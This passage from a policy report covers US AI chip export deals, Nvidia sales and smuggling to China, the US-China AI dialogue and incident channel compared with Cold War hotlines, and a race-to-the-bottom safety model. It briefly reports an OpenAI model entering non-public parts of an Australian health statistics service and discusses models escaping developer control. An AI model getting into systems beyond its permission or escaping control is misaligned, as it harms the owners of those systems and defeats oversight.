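Washington can still enforce the deal, because every large shipment needs a licence. The Commerce Department did not authorise G42 itself to buy chips until November 2025, when it allowed up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, with security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year that press reports had suggested for G42. A quota can therefore overstate what a country has received, and Washington keeps its leverage while that country is waiting for more chips.

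Britain did not need a licence to buy American chips, so its deal did not have to provide for one. Companies pledged the largest sums, including £22 billion from Microsoft, but the memorandum did not oblige them to spend the money.

The British memorandum addresses safety through an agreement between Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models together and exchange staff. This work is useful, but the two institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. The memorandum does not make any company's access to chips depend on the results.

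The deal would also take effect alongside progress on a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal, reportedly because it was dissatisfied with how far Britain had moved on its digital services tax and food standards. Because the deal included the testing clause, a dispute over food standards could put cooperation on AI safety at risk.

### Nvidia's sales to China

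In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from weaker chips designed for China. In December Trump approved exports to China of the H200, a much stronger chip from the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell line, in return for 25% of each sale.

This arrangement was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. In January 2026 the administration got around both rules by routing the chips through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them before they go on to China. The government collects its 25% as an import tariff. For each product, BIS also limited the total computing power a maker could send to China to half of what it sold to American customers.

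The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

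If all 879,000 chips were H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s, they would equal roughly 4% of the world's frontier AI chips by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, they would bring the US government about $5.5 billion. The government that licenses these sales now earns money when it approves them, which is a poor incentive for a security review.

But very few of these chips seem to have arrived. The committee's records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress of "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. The following month, ByteDance and Tencent were reported to have received about 10,000 chips each, together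 about 2% of the number Washington had approved by May.

Beijing caused most of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission must approve each purchase. The commission wanted companies to keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland, although Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. By then Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing let some H200s in to ease a shortage of training chips but still wanted China to become self-sufficient.

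Nvidia's outlook for the quarter after October assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This forecast is not a record of deliveries, and Nvidia has good reason to be cautious with investors. Still, in late 2026 Chinese import policy restricted H200 sales more than American export licensing did.

Beijing saw that Washington could later use China's dependence on American technology, and rationed chip purchases, which weakens the best-known argument for selling. Opponents of chip controls, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that restrictions shut American firms out of a huge market and speed up China's development of its own chips. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* sets this against the case for controls, which is that less compute limits China's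 ability to train the most advanced models independently. The lost market has also done little visible harm to Nvidia, which reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, up 110% in a year.

### Smuggled servers and rented chips

Chinese companies can also obtain American chips without a licence. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that this was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were being smuggled to China.

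Huang explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which assemble them into larger machines. A server may then pass through a distributor and a cloud company before anyone switches it on. Each seller knows its own customer but may know little about that customer's buyers, so a chip that was easy to count at the factory can be untraceable three sales later.

The committee was especially interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that recent media reports have linked to possible chip diversion. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that she was a Chinese agent or that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed Nvidia had never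 sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

That is a narrower claim than saying that Nvidia's customers did not divert chips, because it depends on what Nvidia believed. A supplier that asks few questions will have fewer reasons for suspicion. Export law partly deals with this by treating deliberate disregard of the facts as knowledge, though investigators have to prove that the disregard was deliberate.

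The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Figures from court cases are firmer but much smaller. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump approved H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had relabelled some of the chips with the name of an invented company.

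Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and it has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diverted chips. But the monitoring software Nvidia previewed in December 2025 was optional for customers, and smugglers are unlikely to install it.

A Chinese developer can train a model without importing chips by renting them in a foreign data centre. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, naming Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly do this.

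The rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to close this gap. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to firms that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share resources count together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work across them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

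Satellites cannot reliably find sites that small, so the government will depend heavily on operators' own records to enforce the limit. An operator can keep its rentals below 760 chips, and a customer can hide its owners behind a shell company.

The rule's origin was also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury and the National Security Council may have acted faster than BIS would have, but they may also have had less experience with how companies get around BIS rules. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises technology companies, says some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals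 were legal are contestable.

The US government now restricts renting chips to Chinese companies while allowing large direct sales to some of them. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips for China were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). One reason for the difference may be that foreign data centres can offer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. But the rental rule also covers the H200, so a Malaysian operator may need permission to rent a thousand H200s to a Chinese firm that is licensed to buy them.

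### What middle powers can bargain with

The new rule affects Southeast Asian companies as well as their Chinese customers. A Malaysian or Indonesian cloud company must now get a licence for its chips, while an American company building in the same country can qualify for an exclusion that only requires its supplier to report the transaction. This makes sense if Washington trusts American operators to screen their customers, but it also gives those operators an advantage over local competitors and leaves more of the region's compute under foreign management.

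Governments that depend on American AI chips accept terms they would probably not have chosen. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of these chips, so its officials now help enforce US policy. Wilkinson and colleagues found that fear of losing supplies also weakens support for strict AI rules.

Other governments' bargaining power with the United States varies widely. The UAE has money, cheap energy and land, and it could plausibly turn to China, so Washington had reasons to offer it good terms. Britain has one of the best government teams for testing models, but the suspension of its deal suggests that this expertise matters less to Washington than trade. The Netherlands and Taiwan have much more leverage in principle, because nobody can replace ASML or TSMC soon, but the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China largely at American urging,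 and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

Leicht argues that Washington wants little from other countries on AI itself, though it may want concessions on manufacturing, military bases or intelligence. It can therefore trade chips for things that do nothing to make AI safer, and it gets better terms by negotiating with each government separately. Middle powers could resist by agreeing on common minimum terms before they negotiate. That would be hard to sustain, because the first country to accept less might get its chips sooner.

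A rival supplier would help them more. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of US and Chinese efforts to build AI partnerships. The United States offers better chips, along with packages of American hardware and models, while China offers cheap open-weight models and small numbers of Huawei's Ascend chips.

The Chinese offer carried risks for buyers. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. The following week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei chips for a national AI system, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Supply was also a problem. Kessler told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and would sell most of them in China.

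China's models are a more practical alternative than its chips because a government can download them and run them on hardware it already owns. A country that does so no longer depends on an American developer, though it may still need American chips to run the model at scale.

### Safety standards or lost leverage

Supporters of these deals can argue that American technology brings American safeguards. If the UAE must screen cloud customers and report on its chips, Emirati companies learn habits they might not adopt when buying from Huawei. Malaysia's permits and the reporting conditions on G42's licence are some evidence for this.

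These conditions, however, spread security practice. They protect chips from theft and diversion but do not cover what an authorised user trains on them. G42 has also published a safety framework for its models, but this cannot be credited to the Emirati deal, because G42 signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and released the framework in February 2025, three months before the deal. The British deal promotes the testing of models but does not make anything conditional on it.

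Critics argue that Washington is giving away the one tool a future agreement would need. If a government had to keep its promises to receive each shipment, it would have a continuing reason to keep them, but nobody can take a chip back once it is running. The approvals of exports to China fit this criticism well. Trump allowed H200 exports in return for a share of the money, and the published terms included no safety commitment from China. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, cited by CSIS, said the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the Beijing summit in May 2026.

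But Washington keeps some leverage after the chips are delivered. Developers want faster chips every year or two, so a buyer with 100,000 H200s will still want the next generation, and an American company that runs a data centre abroad can cut off a customer there even after the chips have arrived. For both reasons, the UAE deal leaves Washington with considerable influence. A direct sale to a Chinese company leaves Washington with much less, because the buyer runs the chips itself and the Chinese government is trying to replace American suppliers.

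Refusing to sell chips may also push buyers toward smugglers, and a smuggled chip is worse for a future agreement than a licensed one because inspectors would not know it existed. A licensed chip comes with a recorded buyer and, in some cases, regular reports. The US government could use those records to start a shared register of compute, but under the present deals only it receives the reports.

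## The dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China

The United States would have to negotiate any shared register of compute with China, and the two governments have discussed AI only intermittently since 2024. Their talks have produced one understanding about nuclear weapons that both sides announced, and another about military AI that only the American side has described. The two governments have also agreed to set up an incident channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but have not published any rules for it.

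### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, a difference Brookings calls a mismatch.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done before, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. In separate accounts issued afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities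 for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the talks as "modest".

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment does not cover AI in the early-warning systems that such a decision would depend on, and neither government can check whether the other complies. But both governments published the commitment in much the same words, which they have rarely done since.

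Neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of US administration in January 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to who had staffed the channel.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Interest in the dialogue revived when American models began to find software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that he was right to put AI on the agenda, because Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities and people could use a model from either country to cause harm anywhere.

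On 17 May the White House published its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda.

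The dialogue began on 20 September in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng were holding trade talks. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent told CNBC he wanted protocols that would give both sides a common understanding of the main risks. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, the risks he named were non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, and AI agents that escape control.

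Economic officials had therefore taken over from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva. Bessent and He are much more senior than those officials and can offer concessions in other areas. But they also had to negotiate the future of a tariff truce, which the leaders extended by only two months. If the truce collapses, the same two people will have to keep the AI dialogue going during a trade war.

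Xi and Trump then agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise differ very little.

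The difference in terms is probably only one of wording, since the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use the term for a system far more capable than any human, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the American text does not cover ordinary models.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed to have their militaries sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and neither government has explained how the two would work together if an AI system caused a military incident.

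At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist asked Guo whether China had moved towards the American approach, which is limited to AI safety and warnings between particular parties. Guo replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China can therefore take part in talks with the United States without accepting that they should replace governance through the United Nations.

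### Shenzhen and the November session

The next session was due in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the Chinese summary of the September agreement listed neither topic. The governments had not announced a separate date for the session by then.

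Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and He Lifeng attended. Neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor Bessent's interview about it the next day mentions a separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as scheduled for that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Officials may have met privately, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session. No testing method, contact point or definition of an incident has become public as a result.

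Bessent did report one new understanding. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It records Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times.

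| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue (September)** | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Next session (September)** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **What the channel covers (September)** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| **Human control (November)** | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | AI always stays under human control, with no mention of the military |
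| **Cooperation on AI (November)** | Bessent stresses that competition continues | Xi calls for coordination on safety; Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence" |

Trump's proposal appears in the Chinese-language account but not in the shorter official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The English version may simply be a summary, since it also leaves out other details.

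Bessent also described the military understanding in two ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi committed to in Lima, because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

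If China confirmed Bessent's version, the Lima commitment would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, which would be real progress. Until then, his version is an American official's account of a conversation. Xi's general phrase is compatible with it but does not commit China to it.

### What a warning would need

Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. For this to work, officials would need to know when to send a warning, whom to send it to, what to include, and how to respond to one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give. Neither government had publicly specified any of these details by mid-November.

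Bessent's list of risks suggests what he thinks should trigger a warning, but it doesn't set a threshold, so it is unclear whether a near miss, such as a model that almost escapes from a laboratory, would count. The phrase "its models" is also ambiguous. If a criminal in a third country alters a Chinese open-weight model and runs it in an American data centre, each government could reasonably expect the other to send the warning.

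A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce so many notices that officials would stop reading them carefully. With a high one, the first message would arrive when the damage was already serious. Governments could avoid both problems by grading incidents, with routine reports for near misses and an urgent line for incidents still under way.

Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither can be on call around the clock. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a warning sent in the middle of one capital's working day reaches the other at night. Each side needs someone on duty who understands the technical content and knows whom to call. That person could work for a cyber agency, a military command or an AI institute. The choice matters because an official in a military command may treat a message about a runaway model as a sign of an attack, while one in a technical agency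 may be too junior to wake a minister.

A government also has to learn of an incident before it can notify the other. Companies own most frontier models, and nothing the two governments have published requires developers to report incidents to the people who would operate the channel. A company might prefer to investigate quietly for a week, especially if the incident could lead to an export order or a lawsuit.

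A useful warning would identify the model, the systems it has entered, whether it is still running, and how to stop it. Some of this is dangerous to share. If a model has broken in through an unknown flaw in banking software, the other government could use a full description to do the same. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. For an urgent warning, that might mean sending the network addresses an agent is using but not the flaw it exploited.

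The two governments have not announced any duty to answer a warning, investigate it or shut anything down. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A scholar at Tsinghua CISS has the same worry, according to aisafetychina.

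A warning alone may not remove this danger, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. If the sender announced that it would cut off the model at 14:00 and the intrusion stopped then, the recipient would have evidence that the sender was at least trying to help. A promise to investigate later would provide much less evidence.

### Hotlines and conduct at sea

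Officials and journalists have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to transmit, translate and deliver. The short memorandum that the governments signed in Geneva on 20 June 1963 specified a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and teleprinters at both ends. The hotline carried text rather than speech so that leaders would have time to think and translators would make fewer mistakes.

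A channel can be useful even if the emergencies it is meant for are left undefined. The hotline memorandum did not define an emergency, but it made each government responsible for keeping its end working continuously and delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators sent test messages every hour. The hotline was ready when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were on their way only to help the ship.

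Failing to define which events call for using the channel is riskier for AI than it was for the hotline. In 1967 the two leaders already knew there was a war and used the hotline to explain what they were doing. An AI incident may be visible only to the developer, so unless the developer's government has a duty to report it, the other government may not know to ask about it.

A later agreement came closer to solving this problem. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The government whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it. For AI, the equivalent would be a duty to report a model that has escaped its developer's control and to try to shut it down.

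The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It dealt with ordinary conduct. In the 1960s their warships and aircraft often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, scraped hulls with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Each side had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and the navies met every year to review them.

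| | AI incident channel | 1963 hotline | 1971 accidents agreement | 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A "serious incident", not defined | An "emergency", not defined | A possible nuclear detonation that could risk war | A collision, damage or other incident at sea |
| **Who communicates** | Not announced | Heads of government, through staffed terminals | Governments, mainly by hotline in urgent cases | Naval attachés |
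| **Required conduct** | None announced | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly | Notify at once and make the weapon harmless | Keep clear, do not simulate attacks, announce dangerous exercises |

With these rules, a captain did not have to guess what the other side intended. If a Soviet ship aimed its guns at an American one, both navies knew the Soviet captain had broken a rule, and they could discuss it at the next review. Collisions became less common, but the agreement did not prevent every confrontation. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

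An AI version of the rules for naval encounters could ban tests of hacking agents on systems connected to the internet, require agents to carry a mark identifying their operator, set a deadline for shutting down an escaped model, and require advance notice of unusually risky tests. These rules would be harder to apply than the naval ones because a captain can see where a gun is pointing, while investigators may need weeks to trace an intrusion. Navies also answer to their governments, but Washington and Beijing would first have to impose the rules on private developers, and the Trump administration has preferred to let developers police themselves.

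An AI channel with no agreed duty to answer could also fail because China has tended to suspend communication to show displeasure. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled military talks on maritime safety, which the two countries had held since the 1990s, in response to a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the House of Representatives. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. American officials, by contrast, regard communication as most useful when relations are bad.

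### An opening or a substitute

The best argument for the channel is that it is achievable now. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told ThePrint before the September talks that a place to share observations and jointly monitor incidents would be an important starting point, though results would probably be limited. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, in Beijing, welcomed the summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management, telling the Associated Press that it suggested an effort to make the current stability "more durable and institutionalized".

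The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes using the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns, share research and explore slowing the most dangerous development. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Tsinghua scholar calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrower work, such as exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises on AI-related scenarios. Exercises seem especially worthwhile because officials would discover missing phone numbers and disputed definitions before a real incident.

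Cold War history gives this view some support. Six weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum, they and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The incidents-at-sea agreement came one day before the first treaties limiting nuclear weapons and missile defences. Crisis communication clearly did not prevent limits in either case, but it probably did not cause them, because both governments already wanted limits and were negotiating them at the same time.

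The current American government does not want new rules on AI. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The channel helps such a government politically, because when other countries ask what it is doing about AI risks, it can point to a dialogue and a hotline that require nothing of its developers. The channel also deals only with incidents that have already happened, so even if it worked perfectly, companies would be as free as before to build the next model.

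So far there is little sign that the channel has eased the pressure. Twenty countries called for mandatory testing a few days before the Washington summit, and Guterres asked for a global framework two months after it. The channel could give Beijing and Washington a shared excuse for declining such calls, but China's concerns make this less likely. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models strictly enough.

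On balance, the channel is worth having even if it never leads to limits, because either side could mistake an accident for an attack with or without a treaty. Its value depends on practical steps that do not require a broader agreement. Within weeks, the two governments could name a contact point, start sending a daily test message and write a one-page form for warnings. If they still have not done so after several more summits, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

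### Chips in exchange for safety commitments

Limits would require the United States to offer something China wants, and American chips are an obvious candidate. Brookings says the two governments need to address how the dialogue relates to chip export controls, along with open-source models and China's access to American models. China has linked the dialogue to export controls since Geneva, where it complained about American restrictions. In an exchange, the United States would license more or better chips, and China would accept, for example, common tests for its most capable models and outside monitoring of the data centres that received the chips.

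The strongest argument for linking chip exports to AI safety is that Washington already lets companies sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, and could have asked for a safety commitment as well.

The main difficulty is timing. Suppose Washington promised 400,000 chips in return for regular testing. If it delivered them all in the first month, Beijing would lose nothing by ending the tests in the second. If it sent 50,000 every three months, after each round of tests, Beijing could gain at most one unearned instalment by cheating and would lose all the later ones. This is the condition for compliance in the two-state game, with the loss of future chips as the penalty. The arrangement weakens towards the end, when few chips remain. It also requires Beijing to believe that Washington will not stop deliveries because of a dispute over soybeans or Taiwan.

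A more basic objection to an exchange is that more compute would let Chinese developers train more dangerous models, so the concession could increase the risk the agreement was meant to reduce. If Washington traded away controls that it has always justified by national security, it would also support China's complaint that the controls are really about economic competition. Bessent seems to share at least the first concern. He said after Shenzhen that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

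The two sides may not want the same deal. Beijing has bought few of the H200s that Washington already allows. It would presumably ask for a stronger chip or for the machines to make its own chips, which Washington is least willing to sell. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US government tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. An exchange therefore looks unlikely for now, though the leaders will have another chance to discuss it at the December summit in Miami.

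### States outside the room

The channel covers warnings between the two governments, so other countries depend on what Washington and Beijing choose to tell them. An escaped model could just as easily enter a system in a third country. EconoTimes mentions that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026. The September agreement would not have required either government to tell Australia.

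Other governments have some reason to welcome the talks between the United States and China. They would suffer badly from a conflict that began with a misunderstood AI failure, and any testing method that both powers accepted would be a good candidate for a common standard. But other governments would have had no say in that method. The United States and China might also agree to keep embarrassing incidents to themselves, since both have large AI industries.

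Some Chinese commentators argue that Washington sought a dialogue partly because it feared losing ground after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026). This explanation is flattering to Beijing, and the spread of hacking capabilities fits the timing at least as well.

Bilateral arrangements can spread to other countries. France and Britain got their own hotlines to Moscow in the 1960s, and Britain signed an incidents-at-sea agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986. In 2014 more than 20 Pacific navies, including the American and Chinese ones, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. According to aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS proposes extending the Lima commitment to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, bringing it into the UN, and adding more detailed procedures for assessing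 risk.

The United States and China could begin to extend the incident channel by promising to forward any warning that concerns another country's systems. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents works on the same principle, and the promise would not require either power to accept a limit on its models. It would also help both powers, because a government that detects an unexplained attack on its hospitals, and has received no warning, may blame whichever of them it trusts less.

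## How competition works without common limits

No agreement between states, including the incident channel between the United States and China, limits how quickly companies build new models, so each developer sets its own pace while watching its rivals. Many people in the field expect this to make developers less careful. That argument usually starts with a short mathematical model from 2013.

### A race between teams

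*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

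A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

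s = μ/(n × e), or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, teams in a two-team race each choose a safety level of 0.5, and teams in a five-team race each choose 0.2. Halving the enmity doubles these levels to 1 and 0.4. The last column of the table uses the paper's formula for a race in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

| | Safety, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities public |
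|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 0.2 | 80% | 83% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |

Nobody has measured μ or e, so these percentages matter for how they change, not as estimates of real danger. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge of capabilities, because close rivals then know how close they are. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes just enough risk to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. Its safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.8, and one with a lead of 0.1 chooses only 0.1.

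### What the default arrangements change

Each default arrangement acts on a different part of this model, and some act on more than one.

| Arrangement | What it changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Company safety frameworks** | Safety (s) | Raise it, though a rival's weaker safeguards can lower it again |
| **US release controls and the EU's AI Act** | Safety (s) | Set a minimum for the models they cover |
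| **Chip export controls** | Spread of capabilities | Hold back Chinese developers; licensed sales and smuggling reduce the effect |
| **US–China dialogue** | Enmity (e) | May lower it a little |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Information | Reveal how careful a company is, and sometimes how capable |

OpenAI is free to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's. This resembles the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others.

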